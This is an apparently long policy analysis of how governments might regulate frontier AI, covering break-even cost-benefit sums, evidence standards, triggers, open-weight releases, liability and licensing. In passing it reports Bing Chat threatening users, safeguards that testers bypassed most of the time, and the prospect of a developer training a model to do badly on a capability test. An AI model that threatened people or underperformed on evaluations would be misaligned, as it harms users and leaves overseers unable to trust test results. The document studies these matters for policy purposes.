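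Suppose a rule would cost $400 million a year, mostly through delay, and is meant to prevent a harm of $50 billion. Nobody knows how likely the harm is. Officials can still work out how likely it would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. If C is the yearly cost, H the size of the harm, and e the proportion by which the rule cuts the chance of it, the break-even probability is

p = C / (e × H).

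A rule that costs $400 million a year and cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm by 40% is worth having if the yearly chance of that harm without the rule is above 2% ($400 million divided by $20 billion). If the rule cuts the chance by only 10%, it is worth having only if the yearly chance without it is above 8% ($400 million divided by $5 billion).

| Yearly cost of the rule | Cuts the chance by 10% | Cuts it by 20% | Cuts it by 40% |
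|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| $400 million | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| $800 million | 16% | 8% | 4% |

Evaluation can help most by narrowing the estimate of e. Tests that compare a new model with older ones, and uplift studies that compare people using each, give evidence about m, the share of the risk that the covered models add. Attempts to bypass safeguards give evidence about k, the share of that added risk the rule would prevent. A rule that required only safeguards as weak as GLM-5.3's, which failed at least 64% of the time in Anthropic's tests, would prevent at most 36% of the added risk, and less against attackers who keep trying. If the covered models accounted for half of the total risk, e would be at most 18%.

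The evaluator may not need a precise estimate of e. If officials agree that the yearly chance of harm is around 4%, the rule breaks even when e is 20%, so they only have to learn whether e is above or below 20%.

Testing is much less useful for estimating the probability of the harm itself, which also depends on what attackers and victims do. Incident records can provide an estimate for fraud or bad medical advice, which happen often enough to count, but the probability of a first attack of its kind will remain a matter of judgement.

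### What the method handles badly

Catastrophes with no track record are the hardest case. If the harm were $5 trillion instead of $50 billion, the rule that cuts risk by 40% would break even at a yearly probability of 0.02%, or one in 5,000. At one in 50,000, the same rule would cost ten times its expected benefit, and no test or expert can reliably distinguish the two probabilities. If the assumed harm is large enough, almost any rule would pass the calculation, even with little evidence of the risk. The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing $50 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, although many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble.

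Official guidance gives only modest help here. The UK government tells analysts to consider rare and extreme outcomes, and warns that ordinary confidence intervals often miss them. But its standard appraisal period for regulations is ten years, so an appraisal would normally leave out a disaster that a rule might prevent in year 15.

Some harms occur at a known rate but have no agreed dollar value. Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit discrimination and loss of privacy, because these are violations of rights, and the same doubt applies to giving them a dollar value. Break-even analysis can avoid part of this difficulty by solving for the dollar value instead of the probability. If a rule against apps that make intimate images without consent cost $20 million a year and spared 10,000 people, it would be worth having if sparing each person were worth at least $2,000. Most people would agree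 that it is, without settling on an exact figure.

A total can also conceal who pays and who gains. The 2003 circular has American agencies describe these effects separately, while British analysts may give more weight to people with lower incomes. The weight is

(national median income / the group's median income)^1.3.

Households with half the median income get a weight of about 2.5. A rule that costs developers £100 million and saves these households £90 million fails an unweighted test. With the weight, the savings count as about £220 million and the rule passes easily. Analysts must show both versions, which leaves the moral choice to ministers.

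AI systems change faster than any of this guidance allows for. An American agency often takes more than a year to finish a rule, while the hacking score of Z.ai's open-weight models more than doubled between June and August 2026. A new model can raise the risk a rule addresses, and a strong open-weight release from a country the rule does not reach can remove most of the rule's benefit. A rule expected to cut the risk by 40% could cut it by only 10% by the time it takes effect. An agency could therefore publish its formula and inputs so that anyone can redo the calculation when new test results arrive.

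### The case for doing the sum anyway

Sunstein (2024) defends break-even analysis for cases where a full estimate of costs and benefits would be speculative. Agencies should quantify what they can, acknowledge what they can't, and ask how large the missing part would have to be for the rule to break even. One of his examples is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The costs exceeded the benefits that officials could price, but officials could not price the grief of a parent who had backed over a child. OMB recommends this kind of analysis as an aid to judgement, but Sunstein would let it settle far more decisions.

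An agency can calculate a threshold of 2% and then announce that the real probability is higher, or pick a value for e that favors the rule. The calculation can't prevent this if an administration has already made up its mind. Opponents can abuse it too. *Could Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis Stop Frontier AI* suggests that rival agencies or lobbyists might attack a frontier AI rule through its cost-benefit analysis, though it doesn't estimate how likely this is to work.

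The defence is that the assumption that determines the result is at least written down, so others can dispute it. If the risk stays constant, a yearly chance of 8% implies a 57% chance of at least one $50 billion disaster in ten years. Anyone who supports the weaker rule on this benefit alone must therefore think such a disaster is more likely than not within a decade. A yearly chance of 2% implies an 18% chance over the same period, so an opponent of the stronger rule who accepts the other figures must argue that the true risk is lower.

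## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is complete

A break-even probability is how likely a harm must be for a rule's expected benefits to equal its costs. Officials must still decide whether to adopt the rule now or wait for better evidence. Waiting does a lot of damage if the harm turns out to be real, and so does acting if it doesn't. Either mistake is worse if it can't be undone.

### The dispute over evidence standards

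In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on models costing more than $100 million to train. During the debate over the bill, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), asking that "highly committal policy" rest on evidence of risk that meets a "high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation might do more harm than good if its drafters did not clearly understand the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

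Bommasani and colleagues did not define a committal policy or a high standard of evidence. A policy might be committal because it is expensive, because legislators would struggle to repeal it, or because companies would build their products around it. A high standard might require proof that harm has already happened, or only good reasons to expect it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can postpone action indefinitely, because much of it will not appear unless somebody demands it. Developers hold most of the information and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write about dangers in documents that a court might see.

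A good safety record is also weak evidence against a rare disaster. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was lost in 1986. If each flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 39%.

They argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". This shows that an industry can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes the demand is abusing it. The tobacco companies were also disputing evidence that was already strong. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1964, whereas the evidence on catastrophic harm from AI is still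 thin.

Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies, had business ties that the statement did not disclose. Those ties are relevant to readers, but they don't make the researchers' argument wrong.

The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest, and neither proposes a licence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, such as a ban on deploying certain models in certain ways, from process regulation, which makes developers document and report what they do. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. Their 15 proposals are all process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency,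 suggest a registry of capable models, and call for tests before release and reports of harm afterwards.

Researchers still disagree about how good the criteria must be before a government demands information. Bommasani and colleagues see no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act, and want more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues would use a crude threshold in the meantime, because the worst result of a badly designed registration rule is that some companies fill in an unnecessary form.

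Casper and colleagues have the better argument about registration and basic reporting, since even by pessimistic estimates these duties would take one employee a few months. Their case is weaker for independent assessments, which take longer and require access to trade secrets. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one of their 15 proposals, a government AI institute, while the EU had adopted nine. California and New York have since passed transparency laws for frontier developers.

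A standard of evidence also needs to specify what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. The choice matters a great deal for cyberattacks, because anyone who accepts tests has to take the models' success on UK AISI's simulated network seriously, while anyone who insists on observed mass harm can dismiss it.

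### A two-period example

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. It is zero if nothing officials might learn would change their decision, and it can be large if the decision is close.

Suppose a rule costs $0.4 billion a period. It prevents $1.5 billion of harm a period if the problem it addresses is serious, and none otherwise. There are two periods, and everyone learns at the end of the first whether the problem is serious. Let q be the chance that it is.

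If legislators can repeal the rule, the second period doesn't affect the first decision. Officials will know the truth by then, and will have the rule if they need it and not otherwise, whatever they did before. Acting first therefore pays if

1.5q > 0.4, or q > 0.4 / 1.5 = 27%.

This is the ordinary break-even probability for a single period. When officials can reverse either choice and evidence arrives at the same speed whichever they choose, uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait or to hurry.

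Now suppose that harm in the first period also causes $1 billion of damage in the second, which a later rule cannot prevent. Stolen data that criminals go on using would be an example. Acting first now avoids $2.5 billion if the problem is serious, so it pays if

2.5q > 0.4, or q > 0.4 / 2.5 = 16%.

Suppose instead that there is no lasting damage, but legislators cannot repeal the rule. If the problem turns out not to be serious, which has a chance of 1 − q, society pays another $0.4 billion in the second period for nothing. Acting first pays if

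1.5q > 0.4 + 0.4(1 − q), which gives 1.9q > 0.8, or q > 42%.

If the harm lasts and the rule is permanent, the condition is 2.9q > 0.8, so the threshold is 28%, close to its original value.

These calculations assume that the truth comes out whether or not officials act, but the rule itself may affect what they learn. Suppose nobody would learn anything without it, as Casper and colleagues fear. Officials who waited would know no more in the second period, so if they thought the risk too low to act on at first, they would still do nothing. If the problem is serious, acting in the first period avoids $1.5 billion in harm and teaches officials enough to keep the rule, which is worth a further $1.1 billion after its cost. Acting first is therefore worthwhile if 2.6q > 0.4, which puts the threshold at about 15%.

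If a rule keeps a product out of use, and use is the only way to discover whether the product is harmful, officials cannot learn whether the rule is needed. Having thought the risk high enough to adopt the rule, they would have no reason to repeal it, even if it was useless. The calculation of whether to adopt it is then the same as for a permanent rule.

| Situation | Acting first pays if the chance of a serious problem exceeds |
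|---|---|
| Only the rule produces evidence | 15% |
| Early harm costs another $1 billion later | 16% |
| Legislators can repeal the rule, and the truth comes out anyway | 27% |
| Early harm lasts, and the rule is permanent | 28% |
| The rule is permanent | 42% |
| The rule stops anyone from learning the truth | 42% |

In the example, the permanent rule needs much stronger evidence than the one legislators can repeal, which supports Bommasani and colleagues on committal policy. The example also supports Casper and colleagues on rules that produce evidence. But with these figures, even the permanent rule can be justified when the problem is less likely than not, so demanding proof before adopting it would be asking too much.

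The same figures can be used to estimate how much evaluation is worth. At q = 30%, officials who never learned the truth would keep the rule for both periods, for an expected gain of $100 million. Officials who learned it after one period would have an expected gain of $380 million, because there is a 70% chance that they would find the rule useless and drop it. The information is worth the difference, $280 million. Spending $10 million, CAISI's yearly budget, would therefore be worthwhile here if it had a 4% chance of settling the question. If officials were already 95% sure that the problem was serious, the same information would be worth only $20 million.

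In practice, evidence rarely settles a question so neatly, and most laws fall somewhere between permanent and easy to repeal. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it would have a threshold closer to 27%.

### What the formal models assume

Economists have built more elaborate models of the same choice. Their conclusions seem to conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about what people can reverse and how people learn.

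Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a powerful new technology gradually. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may at some point cause a disaster, and a sector that is using it by then may be unable to switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology only if

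G > μ × λ × η × L.

G is the yearly gain from using the technology, μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck.

If the gain is $10 billion a year and the loss is $2 trillion, with μ at 20%, λ at 10% and η at 50%, the right-hand side is $20 billion. That is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, and after about eight years it reaches 10%. The two sides are then equal, and the sector should adopt from that point. This example holds the gain and the loss fixed, but in the full model both change as the technology improves.

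The result depends on irreversibility, because if a sector can always switch back, η is zero and the reason to wait disappears. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that damage grows with the technology's capability. This leads to their most surprising finding, that faster progress eventually justifies slower adoption when potential damage is large, because the possible disaster grows too and a short delay gives up little compared with the later benefits.

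Finally, they assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely the technology is used. They argue that people can recognise many misuses without wide adoption. That seems reasonable for hacking, which evaluators can test on simulated networks, but it is less reasonable for rare side effects, which may appear only after millions of people have used a product.

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) instead assumes that regulators learn about harms only from real use. Delaying adoption then also delays the discovery of harms, so faster adoption is generally better, especially when people can reverse it. This resembles the case in the table where a rule stops anyone from learning the truth.

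In a newspaper-style essay, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans preferred small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people could find harms while they could still limit the damage. He does not conclude that every product should be released to everyone immediately.

Guerreiro and colleagues work out what such an experiment might look like. A developer can release a product to everyone or first try it on a limited number of users, which they call beta testing. The chance that the trial reveals the product's harms is

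(n / κ)^α,

where n is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and α is below one. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of being informative and one with 250,000 users has a 50% chance. Because the first users add the most information, some testing is always worthwhile in the model when the uncertainty is high.

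Left alone, the developer runs too large a trial and later releases some products it should withdraw, because much of the harm falls on others. Making the developer pay for the harm corrects this if the developer and society agree about the risk. But suppose an optimistic developer would have to pay for all of a $10 billion harm. Society estimates a 2% chance of the harm, which gives an expected cost of $200 million, while the developer estimates a 0.2% chance and expects to pay $20 million. The developer will release a product worth $50 million, although by society's estimate the release does $150 million more harm than good.

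The regulator cannot correct for this optimism with a tax tailored to each developer, because it cannot observe what developers believe, and they would gain by pretending to be more worried than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy limits the size of the trial and then lets the regulator approve or forbid a wider release. When uncertainty is low, the regulator allows full release at once. More than 50 financial regulators run similar trials, following a British programme that began in 2015.

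Their model therefore gives some support to approval regulation, but only for uncertain products and under favourable conditions. The model's regulator pursues society's interests, and nobody captures it or overrules it for political reasons. It can also undo a trial, because a product does no further harm once it is withdrawn.

Before applying any of these models to a particular risk, officials therefore need to know whether people can undo the release and whether they have to use the product to discover the harm. A chatbot's bad advice on cancelling a booking mostly fits Gans's assumptions, since use reveals the errors and the developer can correct them. An AI model that could help build a pathogen is closer to the case Acemoglu and Lensman describe.

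### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Some steps are worth taking under almost any of these assumptions, because they improve later decisions and do little to slow developers down. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) builds a strategy on this idea. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently if they have to. The steps it proposes include reporting and transparency duties, whistleblower protections, government evaluations, better security for model weights, and hiring many more technical experts.

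The argument for acting early assumes that AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what its capabilities, benefits and risks will be. It also assumes that AI is important enough militarily to need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years, so a government that waits for a clear danger will start too late. The last assumption is the most important for policy, and the recent history of the US evaluator supports it. Money alone would not quickly replace experienced staff or secure a director who stays.

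Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to deregulation. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress would have found it hard to reverse and was unlikely to put federal rules in its place. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Opponents of regulation often point out that bad rules last, and a law that forbids rules can last just as long.

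They overstate the case for spending on preparation. They argue that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount, because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost many times over. Whether it would depends on the size of the effect. In the two-period example with a repealable rule, learning the truth is never worth more than about $290 million, although billions are at stake. The limit would be vastly higher for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but not infinite, and governments would still have to choose between useful and useless programmes.

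Critics might also worry that a government better able to regulate will find more reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures gather information and give officials little power to abuse. They left out broader emergency powers, citing the government's dispute with Anthropic. Their answer looks stronger after the June 2026 directive against Fable 5, issued two months after their essay, because officials halted a model even though the government's evaluator was weak.

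Winter and Bullock want governments to act "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but people who disagreed about the evidence in 2024 could disagree just as much about when the need has become clear.

### Triggers set in advance

A government could decide how it will act before it comes under pressure by adopting a trigger, a rule that takes effect only when a specified measurement reaches a specified level. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that matches particular capabilities or demonstrated harms to candidate responses. They hoped that people who disagree about how likely these are could still agree on the response. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that models will soon be able to attack a well-defended network, and someone who thinks the chance is 60%, could both support a rule that applies only if models gain that ability.

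Agreeing on a trigger works only for disagreements about whether the level will be reached. A sceptic who thinks success in tests would not lead to real attacks has no reason to accept the trigger. A company that never expects to reach the level gives up nothing by agreeing, so its agreement is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Several leading developers weakened or dropped promises to pause near danger thresholds as their models became more capable.

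Developers should therefore not have the final say over a trigger, although they may know best what to measure. Legislators have more legitimacy but are slow to correct a mistake. SB 1047 would have written its $100 million cutoff into law. Winter and Bullock note that only months after the bill passed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed cutoff can go out of date.

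Winter and Bullock would let an agency define the covered models and update the definition. They admit that this is less democratic, and that recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much authority Congress can delegate. Legislators could reasonably name the harm, the response and the longest delay allowed, and leave a technical agency to choose the test and publish its reasons for any change. Executive Order 14409 does less than this. Its benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how close a model is to the threshold, and the steps that follow when a model reaches it are voluntary.

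Officials could base a trigger for action on training cost or computing power, the results of capability tests, or incidents. Cost and computing power are easy to check before a model exists but are loosely related to danger, so they are acceptable for deciding who must register, as Casper and colleagues suggest, but poor grounds for stopping a release. Incidents are the best evidence of actual harm, but a trigger that waited for a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. It could count near misses instead, provided that developers did not respond by reporting fewer of them.

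Capability tests seem the best basis for a trigger for action on hacking. The trigger might apply when a model, with its safeguards off, completes a named simulated attack in at least half of 100 runs. Ten runs, the number UK AISI used, would leave too wide a margin of error. The agency would also need to replace the test when models had seen it in training or when nearly all of them passed it.

Even a well-chosen measurement can fail. A developer might train a model to do badly on the test, or stop just below the threshold. A model might also reach the threshold after the danger has passed, for example because defenders have already fixed the flaws that the models exploit, so the rule also needs a condition for ending the response. Or a model might reach the threshold and nobody acts. To make that less likely, the law could make the response take effect automatically after a short period,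 unless an official publishes reasons for stopping it.

A clear trigger could also benefit developers, because a company that knows which result would bring a new duty can plan for it. Uncertainty about the law has drawbacks too. An earlier version of Gans's paper, Gans (2024), cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

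### The test case of openly released weights

Releasing a model's weights to the public is among the least reversible decisions in this field. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make people give up the copies they already have.

This changes the two-period example, because a rule adopted in the second period cannot affect weights already in circulation. If the problem is serious, officials who wait lose the $1.5 billion the rule would have saved in the first period and the $1.1 billion it would have saved, net of its cost, in the second. Acting in the first period is worthwhile if 2.6q > 0.4, so the threshold falls from 27% to 15%.

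That figure applies only to a release that adds a new danger. If people can already download a similar model, restricting one more might avoid only $0.15 billion a period. The rule would cost more than it saved, even if officials were certain the problem was serious. The fact that a release can't be reversed is therefore a strong argument for caution about the first open model at a new level of capability, but a weak one for restricting later models.

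Releasing a model's weights openly also challenges the more optimistic economic models. Open release probably produces a great deal of knowledge, since thousands of independent researchers can examine the weights, which favours Gans's conclusion. But his case is weaker when a release can't be reversed. The approval scheme of Guerreiro and colleagues depends on being able to withdraw the product, so it cannot work once the weights are public.

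A developer can keep much of the ability to reverse a release by first offering the model through its own servers and publishing the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though the gap was too short to learn much. Customers could use the model in the meantime, so the delay would do less harm than a ban. The safeguards would still be in place, so an evaluator would have to investigate separately what people could do without them.

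Theft can also irreversibly release a closed model. Winter and Bullock observe that a developer can hold back a dangerous model only if its weights are secure, because a foreign government that has stolen them already has the capability. Any strategy of waiting therefore requires good security first, but protecting weights was among the weakest areas in the review of companies' voluntary commitments.

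A national trigger cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, and the strongest open models come from China. But it could still start defensive work, such as giving defenders early access to the best models. Open models trail the leading closed ones by some months on cyber tasks, so a test result from a closed model could prompt preparations before open models catch up.

Officials would need to prepare the response in advance. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated attack about three months after Claude Mythos Preview did, and American agencies often take far longer than that to finish a rule.

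## Choosing a remedy, and when licensing is the right one

A government that decides to act should normally choose the least restrictive remedy that would work, since that does the least damage if it has misjudged the problem. Requiring approval before release is about the most restrictive remedy short of a ban.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Market failure | Lightest remedy likely to work | When to go further |
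|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot see how safe a product is | Disclosure of test results, with audits to catch false claims | Buyers ignore the results or cannot interpret them |
| Rivals can copy safety research | Public funding | Developers do not use the methods it pays for |
| Harm falls on outsiders | Liability, or a tax if officials can measure the harm as it happens | Victims cannot trace the harm, or it is too rare to tax |
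| A firm could not pay for the harm | Compulsory insurance | The harm is larger than insurers will cover |
| Developers race each other | A safety standard that binds all of them | Methods change too fast for officials, who could license private regulators instead |
| A supplier has market power | Competition law | High fixed costs would keep rivals out anyway |
| Any of these, where nobody can undo a release | Power to block a particular release | Officials often cannot decide in time, so approval becomes the default |

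Disclosure keeps every product on the market. In the earlier example, careful testing added $5 to a product's cost, and buyers would have paid $20 more if they had known it was safer. If an audit could prove this for less than $15 a unit, it would pay for itself, and the government might only have to punish false claims. But disclosure does little for strangers the product might harm, because they have no say in the purchase.

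Shared research doesn't always need public funding either. In the earlier example of a $20 million testing method, each of the five developers would be $4 million better off if they split the cost. The government might only need to assure them that competition law allows this.

Ending a race requires a rule that binds every developer, but the rule need not make developers ask permission first. In the example of two rivals, each gained $30 million by skipping the tests, whatever the other did. A fine of more than $30 million would end the race if officials caught every offender, and a fine of more than $60 million would end it if they caught half.

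Many campaigners for stricter rules want something like this. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, but not for a licence.

### When liability is enough

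The economist Steven Shavell set out a standard way to choose between lawsuits and regulation in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). The choice depends on four conditions:

1. **Knowledge.** Liability works better if firms know more than officials about the risk and how to reduce it.
2. **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better if the harm could exceed what the firm owns.
3. **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation works better if victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because they cannot tell who caused the harm.
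4. **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everyone.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer had skipped a safeguard that was worth its cost. The developer probably knows its own model best, which favours liability. But officials can compare models from several developers, and they may have intelligence about what criminals are attempting, so the developer's advantage in knowledge is smaller than usual.

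A large developer could easily pay for one hospital's losses, but a start-up might not survive having to pay for an attack on hundreds of hospitals at once. Liability's usual advantage of lower administrative costs is smaller here, because there are few frontier developers to check and tests of hacking ability are cheap.

The chance of a lawsuit is the main difficulty. The hospital may never learn which model the criminal used, and if it does, a court may decide that the criminal alone is responsible. If t is the chance that the victim traces the harm and wins, A is what the developer can pay and H is the harm, the share of the harm that the developer expects to bear through the courts is

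s = t × A / H,

with A / H never counting as more than one.

In the earlier example, a $30 million test was worth running for a developer that bore at least 30% of a $10 billion harm. If t is 25%, a developer that can pay the full amount bears 25% and skips the test, while a developer with only $2 billion bears 5%. A rule that made developers keep usage records and help victims trace attacks might raise t to 40%. The richer developer would then run the test, but the poorer one would still bear only 8%. If the poorer developer also had to carry $8 billion of insurance, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, its share would rise to 40% as well, so two fairly light rules would be enough in this case.

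They would not be enough for an open-weight model that the criminal runs privately, because the developer has no usage records. Shavell's conditions then favour a rule that applies before the harm, but that rule could be a safety standard with penalties, so the conditions do not show that developers should need permission. Shavell also concluded that liability and regulation often work best together, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval of medicines exists alongside lawsuits and professional standards.

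### Regulators fail too

Finding a market failure does not show that a regulator would do better. In "Information and Efficiency" (1969), Harold Demsetz criticized economists for comparing real markets with an ideal alternative, which he called the "nirvana" approach. He wanted them to compare real institutions with one another. That comparison can also favor regulation, since a flawed agency may still be better than a badly flawed market.

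Charles Wolf's "A Theory of Nonmarket Failure" (1979) explains why governments go wrong in predictable ways. Taxpayers fund an agency whether or not its work is useful, so a programme can outlive its purpose. Staff may pursue their own aims, such as a larger budget. A rule can have side effects that the agency doesn't have to answer for, such as customers switching to less safe models from abroad. Officials can also use public power to help the firms they like.

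An approval agency also has an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame an official who approves a model that later causes a disaster, but few people notice the benefits they lost to an unnecessary delay.

Even an honest and competent agency would make many mistakes if dangerous models were rare. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, two of them dangerous. The tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and the agency holds back every flagged model for a year. On average it would hold back 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the models it held back would be harmless.

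If each year of unnecessary delay cost $3 billion, the mistakes would cost $11.4 billion a year. The scheme would be worthwhile only if each dangerous model it stopped would have caused more than about $6.3 billion of harm. If better tests flagged only 2% of harmless models, this threshold would fall to about $1.3 billion. Money spent on evaluation therefore also makes licensing more attractive.

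### What approval offers and what it needs

The case for approval is strongest when nobody can undo a release, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights. Approval also depends less than other remedies on the developer's own calculations. It binds a developer that could not pay for a disaster, one that thinks the danger is exaggerated, and one that would skip a test to keep up with a rival. It makes the developer produce evidence, too. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators can set rules for testing largely because they need the results to decide whether to approve a drug. The drug's label then gives doctors information from those tests.

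But approval works for medicines under conditions that frontier AI may not meet. Carpenter and Ezell list these conditions and say that policy or changes in the industry could create the missing ones. They wrote in 2024, so it is worth checking again which conditions frontier AI meets.

The regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug is an identifiable molecule, but a model can change a great deal when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell found no clear way to decide when a changed model counts as a new product. This is still a problem in 2026. A licence for the model underlying both Fable and Mythos would ignore the difference in their safeguards, but a licence for each combination of model and safeguards might require a new review whenever Anthropic adjusted a filter. The regulator could compromise by approving a model for a particular kind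 of release, such as access through the developer's own servers. The developer would then need another review only if it wanted to publish the weights or the model's capabilities rose substantially.

The risk also has to be measurable. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. For AI, hacking comes closest, since the US and British evaluators broadly agreed about GLM-5.2, but the probability of an attack is still a guess. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or will misbehave on its own, are much weaker. Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators not to impose the toughest restriction just because somebody can imagine a terrible outcome.

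Officials must be able to see what companies do. A drug company has to register a drug before testing it in people, and outside doctors and scientists usually take part. An AI developer can train, test and use a model without involving anybody else. The owner of a large data centre could notice the training run, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, but would not learn what the model can do.

Close supervision also takes staff. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. Frontier AI would need far fewer examiners because it has far fewer companies, but CAISI's budget would not pay for many. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their tests once a drug is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies of them.

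Finally, the regulator has to keep unapproved products out of use. Insurers help do this for medicines by generally paying only for listed products from recognised providers. American authorities could similarly stop companies from selling access to an unapproved foreign model. That would affect most business customers, but the authorities could not prevent a criminal from downloading the model.

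Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Congress could give an evaluator money and a legal right of access fairly quickly, but better tests depend on research, and controlling foreign open-weight models would probably require an agreement with China.

### Third Way and the Center for Data Innovation

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes mandatory review of frontier models, with a ban on releasing any that fail. Sexton argues that voluntary testing lets developers leave whenever they like and leads to decisions based on relationships with officials. Sexton would give defenders of critical infrastructure first access to a new model, make any block on a model temporary and reversible where possible, and publish as much of the reasoning as practical.

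Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in May 2026, objects that models resemble software or speech much more than drugs. The United States has long refused to require government approval for speech, and punishes fraud or defamation afterwards. Sexton could reply that a model which can take over a company's network does more than convey information. That seems right for AI agents, but a model's written answers are closer to ordinary speech, so a licensing law would probably face a constitutional challenge.

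Car regulation in the United States is a precedent for binding standards without prior approval. American manufacturers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal safety standards, and the government checks some cars later and can order a recall. Cars are therefore a poor example of a product that the government vets before it reaches the public, though Sexton cites them as one, along with medicines and nuclear technology.

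They also disagree about politics. Castro warned that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have been much worse if the government could easily hold up all of a company's commercial models. A few weeks later, the government stopped Fable 5 without a licensing law. Sexton therefore argues that a standing veto is "already the status quo" and that a statute would make it more predictable. Castro could answer that misuse of one power is a bad reason to create a larger one covering every release. Both arguments have some force, and together they strengthen the earlier case for a narrow statutory power to stop a model.

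Sexton also complains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but that the government treated it very differently. The evidence for the similarity is a comparison of the two models as coding assistants, which does not show whether they were equally dangerous. Still, a government that treats competitors differently should be able to explain why.

Sexton concedes a good deal to Castro on speed. The memo mentions that the FDA can take years to act, and cites its June 2026 approval of a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had already used for years. A legal deadline for reviews would avoid delays that long but could lead to rushed decisions.

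Castro would give CAISI more money, improve cybersecurity and develop safeguards for specific risks. These are sensible proposals, but a developer could decline to adopt the safeguards. Sexton's plan would require somebody to decide whether a model is "safe to release", which the available tests often cannot establish. Castro is more persuasive about the cost of reviewing every model, and Sexton about the weakness of voluntary promises. Sexton also wants more money for CAISI, and suggests at least $100 million a year.

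### Licensed private regulators

Sexton would also accept review by private companies that the government licenses. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed such a scheme, called "regulatory markets", in 2019. The government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer must hire one, and the regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods. Congressional bills call such companies independent verification organisations.

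One argument for licensed verifiers is that the government cannot run the right tests itself, because nobody has invented them yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, predicts that licensed verifiers would attract investment and talent to work that a few small groups, such as METR, now do with whatever access they can negotiate. This could well happen, but if nobody can say when a model has had enough testing, the government will also struggle to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

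Developers would pay the verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid for ratings on mortgage securities that later collapsed. Suppose a verifier would lose a client worth $5 million if it failed that client's model. If it passes a model that should fail, officials have a 10% chance of discovering this and revoking the verifier's licence, which is worth $40 million. The expected penalty is $4 million, so the verifier makes more money by passing the model. If officials rechecked enough models to raise the chance to 20%, the expected penalty would be $8 million, which is more than the client is worth.

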